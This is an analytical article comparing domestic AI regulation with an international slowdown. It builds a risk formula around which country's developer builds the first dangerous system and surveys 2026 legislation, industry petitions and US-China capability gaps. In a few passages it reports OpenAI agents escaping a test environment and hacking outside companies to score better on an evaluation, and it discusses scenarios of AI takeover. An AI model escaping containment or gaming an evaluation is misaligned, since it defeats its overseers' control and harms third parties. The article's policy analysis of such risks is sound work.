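# Domestic AI regulation or an international slowdown: how the choice depends on who builds dangerous systems first

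## The two policies and the argument between them

A government that fears what advanced artificial intelligence could do has two broad ways to restrain the companies that build it. The first is domestic regulation, which means imposing binding rules on the developers within its reach without waiting for other governments to do the same. A state within a federation, such as California, can also do this. The second is to seek an international slowdown, an agreement among the countries with leading developers to limit the pace of AI development, with some means of checking compliance. Both policies aim to prevent a catastrophe from a dangerous system, meaning an AI system that could do enormous harm because someone misuses it or because its operators lose control of it.

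Domestic rules bind only domestic developers. American law can make an American company test, wait or stop before it builds the first dangerous system, but it can't do the same to a Chinese company that is on course to get there first. An international slowdown would cover both companies, but only if governments agree on one and then keep to it. The choice therefore depends on how likely a domestic developer is to be first, and a short formula can use that probability to compare the two policies. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, though the reasoning applies to any state with its own AI developers.

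A domestic rule can also change who is first. The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, and a developer's lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies lead by eight months and that their rivals' speed does not depend on theirs. A law that delays the American companies by two months uses up part of that lead, while one that delays them by a year uses up all of it and puts developers the law does not bind at the frontier. Both laws are unilateral slowdowns, in which one state slows its own developers while others remain free to continue.

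Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also weaken domestic rules. Once a foreign company has published such a model, no rule for domestic developers can withdraw it, and people inside the regulating country can run it too. American companies and policymakers were already worried in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were catching up, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

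### Domestic rules, from disclosure to bans

How much of its lead a country gives up by regulating AI depends on the rule. The American laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from paperwork requirements to bans.

The lightest rules are duties to disclose. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois act, SB 315, are all law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported all three as transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that they were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. He preferred such laws because nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take in 2023 and 2024, and disclosure would provide evidence for more precise rules later. These duties take staff time but hardly delay the next model, and they may not change much else.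 In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He expects less careful companies to game reporting duties more freely.

Mandatory testing goes further, because a regulator can act on the result. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. But companies build models, and often use them internally, well before releasing them. One of the models that broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 was an unreleased research system, so a check at release would have come too late.

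Amodei's next proposal closes part of that gap. On 30 November 2026 he published an outline of possible federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and "pacing the frontier". The Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that the rules would apply only to frontier companies, which would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could then block training and internal use as well as release.

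The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. During this period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. This would probably delay the next models by less than the full waiting period, because the company's staff and older models could keep working on them. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The pacing principle could cause much longer delays. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, so a developer whose safety work had stalled might wait indefinitely. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can say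 how many months the law would delay development.

Amodei's outline is an essay, and its chances of becoming law depend partly on whether his company, Anthropic, lobbies for it. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agreed with many of the proposals but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported by then was an industry draft that included none of these measures. Anthropic has applied a small version of the policy to itself by postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents the delay as an experiment, not a standing commitment.

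The strictest proposals are outright bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses of Congress in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until there is a new federal agency to protect the public, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The sponsors define superintelligence by a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's models had already got into secured systems by July, so the ban's reach depends a good deal on how many of these abilities a system must have at once. When Amodei published his outline, Casar replied that laws were better than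 blog posts and that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### What has become law

As of early December 2026, states have enacted the disclosure laws, but Congress has passed neither a testing regime nor a ban. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, attributes the federal stall largely to Republicans who followed President Donald Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. In June 2026, the executive branch nevertheless took two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, out of use for some weeks. It relied on export control law because no federal AI safety statute existed.

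Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities fall short of the two thirds that Congress needs to override a veto. Until the next presidential election, a federal law that slows American developers needs either Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

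The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the clearest path to passage, is moderate. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in June with Democratic support. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". For most developers, most of the time, this is closer to SB 53 than to a waiting period, though there is no obvious limit on how long the emergency power could delay work.

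Its treatment of state law is in dispute. Whether federal law preempts, or overrides, state law would determine if California and New York can keep their rules or add stricter ones. Trump tried to override state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Pressure may still work where legal authority is doubtful. Colorado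 replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The industry's case for a single standard is about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that conflicting state rules burden small firms most, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Neither outcome would constrain developers outside the United States.

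### The objection that rivals will take the lead

Zach Stein-Perlman's blog post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* sets out the standard worry that strict domestic rules might slow American progress relative to everyone else's, and that this might make things worse. He uses "China" as shorthand for any foreign state that could get ahead, since a company might also escape the rules by effectively moving to a third country such as Canada.

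Stein-Perlman limits the objection to rules that slow the work, such as strong regulation of large training runs. It doesn't apply to incident reporting or clearer liability. If the United States restricts the publication of AI research or the sharing of model weights, it slows foreign developers instead, because they lose material they would have used. Stein-Perlman adds in a footnote that, to the extent that leading companies already do what a rule requires, the rule doesn't slow them down but doesn't make them much safer either. SB 53 is open to the criticism that it adds little safety, and the stricter parts of Amodei's outline are open to the objection about the lead.

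How much damage a real slowdown would do depends, on Stein-Perlman's account, on several things. One is how far behind the followers are and whether export controls on chips will keep them there. Another is how much American progress feeds foreign progress, because a follower that relies on the leader's published research slows down when the leader does. It also matters how much safer the leading American companies are than their Chinese counterparts; his impression was "a lot". Finally, a country can use up its lead only once, so a government that does so on an early rule may lack it when systems are more dangerous and a delay would be more useful. He concluded that the US government should avoid slowing its leading companies much, but said he would reconsider if foreign developers turned out to be further behind than he believed, or if the American ones turned out to be less safe by comparison.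 He gave these impressions in a post he said he had written quickly, and offered no measurements for any of them. The list is still useful, because evidence can help settle each item.

He also noted that international coordination on safety mostly avoids the problem, a point that advocates of a pause emphasize. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes a mutual pause with China while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The supporter says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and produces witnesses to support this. The activist group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, an AI researcher and a speaker at pause protests, describes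 company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

The reply succeeds in correcting what these people are said to want. It also makes the argument more useful, since the supporter concedes that China might refuse an agreement, or sign one and cheat, and offers to debate that. But it doesn't help someone who wants strong domestic rules now, before any agreement exists. The phrase "almost nobody" has also needed qualification since September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill ends when the United States has set up an agency, whether or not any other country has paused, which makes it a unilateral slowdown at least while it lasts.

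People still confuse the two kinds of pause. Amodei wrote in his November essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz objects that this reason applies only to a pause that excludes those states, and wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone.

### The dispute of 2026

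In the summer of 2026, this argument moved from blogs to a public dispute between the heads of the largest AI companies and the president. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause, according to Axios. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

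A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to carry out a slowdown later. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The petition also did not propose domestic rules.

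Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Support varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces a tally of 546 signers from Anthropic (nearly a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (about 2 per cent). He found xAI conspicuously absent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation. By 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, a New Jersey congressman's statement of support (Gottheimer, 2026).

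In September the demand changed from preparing for a slowdown to starting one. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing. Then, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly building its own next generation. The Hugging Face attack also made him worry that, within six to twelve months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety. His plan starts with outside evaluators in each company, followed by coordination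 among democracies and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei's rivals backed him with unusual speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this endorsed no particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled agreement.

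Trump refused to support a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also reports that he called the companies' fears a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. If the danger is imaginary, no government needs either policy, so only the argument about China bears on the choice between them. That argument has some force even for people who take the danger seriously.

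The Indian Express reported that Amodei also thinks American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. He wants tighter controls on the export of AI chips and on the theft and copying of American models. Unlike Trump, who treats any slowing as a concession, Amodei believes the United States can slow frontier AI development without losing its lead if the slowdown is coordinated.

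David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would lock in Anthropic's position against newer rivals. He said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers in the November essay that one company that ignores good practice can endanger everyone, which is the same reasoning the petitioners apply to countries.

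The September exchange ended in a voluntary pact. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee this. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. They set no limit on the pace of development. At the ceremony Trump said the contest with China would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Amodei signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

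## A formula for comparing the two policies

Two people who agree about almost everything else can choose differently between domestic rules and an international slowdown because one thinks a Chinese company has a one-in-ten chance of building the first dangerous system and the other thinks the chance is seven in ten. A formula with a handful of quantities makes such disagreements easier to locate. It compares the policies only by how much each would lower the chance of a catastrophe from a dangerous AI system. It leaves out the medicines, income and other benefits that people lose when AI arrives later.

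### Risk with no new policy

Call p the probability that the first developer is one the domestic rules would bind. Nationality is only a rough guide to this. If American law could reach a foreign company through its American customers, that company would count towards p, and an American company that had moved abroad to escape the law would not. Call h0 the risk of catastrophe if a domestic developer is first and works under no new rules, and f the risk if a foreign developer is first. The baseline risk, B, is the average of h0 and f, weighted by how likely each kind of developer is to be first:

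B = p·h0 + (1 − p)·f

This version of the formula counts only the first dangerous system. Once somebody has built it, the world either suffers a catastrophe or is safe from then on. That is a large simplification, and removing it can change which policy looks better.

### What domestic rules change

Domestic rules have two effects. They lower the risk from a domestic developer that is first, from h0 to h1, because the company has to test, wait or fix problems. They also lower the chance that a domestic developer is first, from p to p − d, because the rules slow domestic companies relative to the rest. The unit of d is probability, not months. A short delay to companies with a long lead may hardly change who is first. With the rules in force, the risk is:

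(p − d)·h1 + (1 − p + d)·f

Subtracting this from B gives the gain from domestic rules:

p·(h0 − h1) − d·(f − h1)

The first term is the safety improvement, which counts only when a domestic developer would have been first anyway. The second is the risk added by losing the lead, since with probability d a foreign developer with risk f replaces a regulated domestic one with risk h1.

The objection that rivals will take the lead is right only if the second term is larger than the first. This requires d/p, the fraction of its chance of being first that the country gives up, to exceed (h0 − h1)/(f − h1). If foreign developers are no more dangerous than unregulated domestic ones, so that f is no higher than h0, this can't happen, even if the rules eliminate the country's chance of being first. So the objector must show both that China would get ahead and that it would be more dangerous than American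 companies are without the rules.

A fall from h0 to h1 also requires the rules to cover every domestic company near the frontier. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule binding all three would reduce it to 6 per cent. The percentages depend on illustrative inputs, but they show why a voluntary delay like Anthropic's is a poor guide to what a law could achieve.

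### What an international attempt changes

An attempt at an international slowdown can succeed or fail. Call q the probability that states agree on one and keep to it, and g the risk of catastrophe if they do. If the attempt fails, the risk goes back to B plus some extra amount, k. The expected risk is:

q·g + (1 − q)·(B + k)

and the gain over the baseline is:

q·(B − g) − (1 − q)·k

The gain is the chance of success times the improvement success would bring, minus the chance of failure times the harm failure would add.

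One reason to expect g to be lower than h1 is that domestic regulation may buy less time than an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that American rules could buy at most a year or so unless China also regulated, because Chinese companies would catch up in about a year if American ones halted. The group thinks an international agreement could buy years and perhaps decades. It also gives a reason why k might not be zero. During a slowdown, countries accumulate chips that they aren't using to advance AI, and if the agreement then collapses, they can use them all for that at once. Progress might then be faster than it would have been without any agreement.

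### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h0 = 0.20, h1 = 0.15, f = 0.25, d = 0.05, g = 0.08, q = 0.2 and k = 0.01. In this example, foreign developers are somewhat more dangerous than domestic ones, domestic rules remove a quarter of the domestic risk but slightly reduce the domestic lead, and an agreement would work well but has only a one-in-five chance of happening.

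If p is 0.9, the baseline risk is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.205. Domestic rules gain 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.040, more than twice the international attempt's gain of 0.2 × 0.125 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.017. If p is 0.3, the international attempt has the larger gain.

| p | Baseline risk | Gain from domestic rules | Gain from an international attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
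| 0.52 | 0.224 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.235 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

The value of domestic rules changes fourfold between the top and bottom rows, while the value of the international attempt changes by about a third. An agreement binds whoever is first, so p affects its value only through the baseline, which is slightly higher when the more dangerous foreign developers are likely to be first. With these inputs, someone unsure about p is mainly unsure how much domestic rules are worth. In this example, domestic rules do net harm only if they reduce the country's chance of being first by more than half.

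The comparison is slightly biased against the international policy because it assumes that the domestic rules pass. That assumption suits a government with a majority, but a campaigner deciding where to spend effort should multiply the domestic gain by the chance of enactment. At p = 0.9, the two policies would be equally good for the campaigner if the domestic rules had about a 43 per cent chance of passing.

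Some published guesses are far higher than the invented risks. For the sake of example, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. It supposes that a government cap on each company's estimated risk could reduce this to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. That makes h0 − h1 0.35 and d close to zero. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and at 75 per cent with almost no effort on safety. If p is 1, g is 0.07, and q and k keep their invented values, domestic rules gain 0.35 and the international attempt about 0.13. The agreement would need slightly better than even odds to match the domestic gain.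 But Greenblatt's 7 per cent also depends on a great deal of safety work, so the whole difference shouldn't be credited to the agreement.

### When a second developer follows the first

The simplifying assumption that only the first system matters may well be wrong. Suppose an American company builds a dangerous system and no catastrophe follows. A Chinese company that builds one six months later could still cause a catastrophe, unless the first system has somehow made the world safe from the second. Let m be the share of the second developer's risk that remains after the first system arrives. If m is 0, the first system removes that risk, perhaps because its owner uses it to build strong defences. If m is 1, the second system is as dangerous as if the first did not exist.

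Take the case most favourable to domestic rules, in which a domestic developer is certain to be first and the rules cost it none of its lead. A foreign developer follows. The world avoids catastrophe only if it gets past both, so the total risk is:

1 − (1 − h0)·(1 − m·f)

With the invented numbers and m = 1, the risk is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.40. Domestic rules raise the 0.80 to 0.85, which lowers the risk to 0.3625, a gain of 0.0375. An agreement that held each developer to a risk of 0.08 would lower it to 1 − 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.154. Allowing for an 80% chance that the attempt fails, the expected gain is about 0.041.

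So the international policy can be better even when the leader is certainly domestic. Domestic rules are worth less than before because, in a quarter of the cases where they prevent a domestic catastrophe, the follower causes one anyway. The agreement is worth more because it reduces both risks. But its advantage is small, and with these numbers it disappears if m falls below about 0.9.

Multiplying the two chances of survival also treats the two developers' failures as independent. They may not be, since companies in both countries use similar methods. In the extreme case, the Chinese system would fail whenever the American system would. The baseline risk is then 0.25, and domestic rules gain nothing, while the international attempt still gains about 0.026.

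A more detailed model of the same situation has a leading country six months ahead of a follower that does safety research half as productively. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, runs it under two assumptions: that the danger ends when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists, or that the follower continues until it gets there too. These correspond roughly to m = 0 and m = 1. The model gives these chances of catastrophe:

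| | First arrival ends the danger | Follower continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first arrival ends the danger, a year's pause by the leader alone is almost as good as a year's pause by both, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent. The main advantage of an agreement is then that it can last longer, since the follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months. If the follower continues after the first arrival, the leader's pause achieves very little. Even two years of joint pausing leaves a risk of 79 per cent, because the follower resumes afterwards with weaker safety research. An agreement that only postpones the follower's work may therefore not get close to the 0.08 in the invented example, and would have to make that work safer too.

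The levels in the table come largely from the AI Futures Project's example, which Gan used to set up the model, so they are not independent evidence that the risk is that high. The difference between the columns is more informative.

Some domestic rules in Gan's model also backfire, including a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement that researchers use older AI models for their work. These rules lower the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. But when a follower is also racing, they raise the total risk from 80 per cent to 97 and 87 per cent, even if the first arrival is assumed to end the danger. The leader keeps its lead in both cases, so p doesn't change. The total risk rises because the follower spends more time running dangerous systems before the leader arrives.

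In the simple formula, domestic rules can therefore raise m. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that m is 0.2 without rules and 0.6 with them. The domestic developer's own risk still falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but the total risk rises from 0.24 to about 0.28.

This result challenges the AI Futures Project's view that a cap on risk is the best form of domestic regulation if a government can run it competently. The group likes the cap because it slows development late, when AI systems are most dangerous and extra time is most useful. In Gan's model, slowing late lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. The group's answer is that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant, but Gan's ceiling does not allow this. Other domestic rules do much better in the model. Requiring the leader to use only 5 per cent of its computing power to make AI more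 capable and 25 per cent for safety halves the total risk, to 41 per cent, because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

### Costs and reactions outside the formula

Leaving out the benefits of AI favours long delays. In Gan's model, if the first arrival ends the danger, a joint pause of 36 months leaves a risk of 2.3 per cent and one of 48 months leaves 1.5 per cent. On risk alone, the longer pause is always better, although the extra year lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. Gan therefore says that anyone choosing a duration has to count the costs of delay as well. But the omission does not always favour the international policy, because an agreement causes a long delay only if it succeeds, while domestic rules start causing delay as soon as they take effect.

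The formula also has no term for a war that breaks out because one government fears the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. If slower development makes such a war less likely, the formula undervalues a slowdown that holds. A failed negotiation could add to the same fears, which would be a reason to raise k. War is one of three dangers that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) attribute to a race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The other two are that a rival may overtake the country and that humanity may lose control of AI. The formula covers loss of control, and it covers being overtaken to the extent that the rival's systems are more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts, and the formula doesn't rule out doing both.

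An earlier calculation shows how much the result can depend on what is counted. *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, a July 2024 post by the blogger niplav, compared an American race with China against standing aside. It used ranges of values where the formula here uses single numbers. Its average risk of existential catastrophe was 10 per cent if the United States won the race, 20 per cent if China won it, 15 per cent if China built the technology without hurrying, and 2 per cent if a multinational consortium built it. It also rated how good the future would be if humanity survived, at 0.95 if the United States won, 0.8 if China won, and 1 if the consortium built the technology. Racing scored higher than standing aside. Standing aside to campaign for the consortium scored higher than racing if the campaign had a 20 per cent chance of success, but not if it had a 10 per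 cent chance.

The result depended mostly on the ratings. On the post's averages, racing carries a risk of about 14.7 per cent and standing aside about 15 per cent, which is almost the same. The result also depended on an odd feature of the simulation. Niplav gave the United States a lead of about one year but drew the two countries' arrival dates independently, so the United States was first in only about 53 per cent of cases. A commenter suggested setting China's date roughly a year after the American one, with some random variation. The United States would then be first about 84 per cent of the time, and a campaign would need about a 38 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, up from about 12 per cent. Again, a higher p makes the international option harder to justify. The threshold is also high because niplav assumed that China would win the race if the campaign failed, a much heavier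 penalty than the k of 0.01 in the invented example.

Another comment on the same post objected that the post left out the strategic interaction between the two governments. If both would prefer that everyone went slowly, what each does depends on what it expects the other to do, and a calculation that holds the other side's behaviour fixed can favour a race that neither wants. The objection also applies to the formula, which treats f and q as fixed although American policy may influence both. Game-theoretic models of races, discussed under "How much it matters who is first", are meant to account for this interaction.

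### Stein-Perlman's questions in these terms

Most of the questions in Zach Stein-Perlman's September 2023 post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* concern one or two of the quantities above.

| Question | Quantity | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind is China, and how much will chip controls hold it back? | p, d | Who is likely to build dangerous systems first |
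| With a given supply of chips, how committed is China to frontier AI? | p | Who is likely to build dangerous systems first |
| Would foreign developers follow American rules, by choice or because the law reached them? | p, d | What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers |
| How much would a rule slow companies, given what they already do? | h0 − h1, d | What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers |
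| How much does American progress speed up Chinese progress? | d | What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers |
| Could a company escape the rule by moving? | d | What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers |
| Would the United States drop the rule as its lead shrank? | d, h1 | What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers |
| How much safer are American companies than Chinese ones? | f − h0 | How much it matters who is first |
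| Is it safer to have fewer developers at the frontier, in fewer countries? | m | How much it matters who is first |
| Would the rule make China more or less willing to join an agreement? | q | How domestic rules affect the chance of an agreement |

Stein-Perlman considered two of these particularly important: whether American rules can reach foreign developers, and whether companies can effectively move. Both affect which developers the rules bind, so they can change the value of domestic regulation even if nobody's technical progress changes. He thought China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily.

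The list contains little about the international policy. Coordination mostly avoids the problem if an agreement holds, but the comparison also depends on how likely such an agreement is (q), how much risk would remain under it (g), and how much harm a failed attempt would do (k). The evidence on these quantities is in "Whether an international slowdown can be agreed and enforced".

Two of Stein-Perlman's questions have no symbol in the formula. One is how much worse it would be for China to control powerful AI. He answered "moderately", but considered this less important than safety. Someone who considers Chinese dominance a catastrophe in itself can include it in f, which makes any loss of the lead more harmful in the formula. Someone who considers it bad but not catastrophic needs ratings of the future like niplav's.

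The formula can't be used to decide whether to save the lead for later, because it describes a single decision. A government could apply it at two dates, with a lower p at the second because it would already have used some of its lead, but it would have to guess today what h0 and h1 will be then. The section "Choosing a policy while the leader is uncertain" covers the related problem of deciding before p is known.

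## Who is likely to build dangerous systems first

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An American company is therefore most likely to build the first dangerous system. How likely depends on how far ahead American companies are now, and on whether they will still be ahead when dangerous systems become possible. Researchers have measured the present lead many times, but nobody can measure p in the same way, because it is a forecast.

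### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the lead by testing many models, combining each model's results into a single score, and working out how long ago the leader had the score that the follower has today. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of each test as well as the ability of each model, so that models given different tests can be compared on one scale.

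The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method with its own choice of tests. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning (CAISI 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private, on 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's method to hacking alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that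 models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
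| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for open-weight models are a proxy for the gap between the two countries. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons were Chinese, so China was at most as far behind as they were, and closer if a Chinese company had a better closed model.

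Other reports give the US-China gap as a percentage. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI put it at 2.7 per cent in 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported about 3 per cent in October. These percentages don't convert into months, because a follower might close a 3 per cent gap in a few weeks or in most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Arena scores also partly reflect which answers people like.

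### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 per cent on one competition paper against 100, but it trailed by much more on some other tests. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers can't see in advance, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

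Private tests are harder to prepare for. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing any results, while a developer can choose which scores to publish. But V4 Pro also did badly (32 per cent against 71) on hacking challenges that CAISI does not count among its private tests, so some of the disagreement comes from which skills each side tested. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It adds that the gap stayed roughly constant on a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis, but widened on CAISI's measure.

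CAISI excluded the more expensive American models from the price comparison in its report, which left GPT-5.4 mini as the only American model in that comparison. This filter did not affect the estimate of eight months.

The choice of index matters even more for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. K3 debuted third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

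*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated K3's lag by finding the American models that scored just above and just below it. On Artificial Analysis's index, those models were 1.2 to 1.6 months old. On Epoch AI's index, using a preliminary score for K3, they were 4.4 to 5.3 months old. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3, make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, and that index does not adjust for each test's difficulty.

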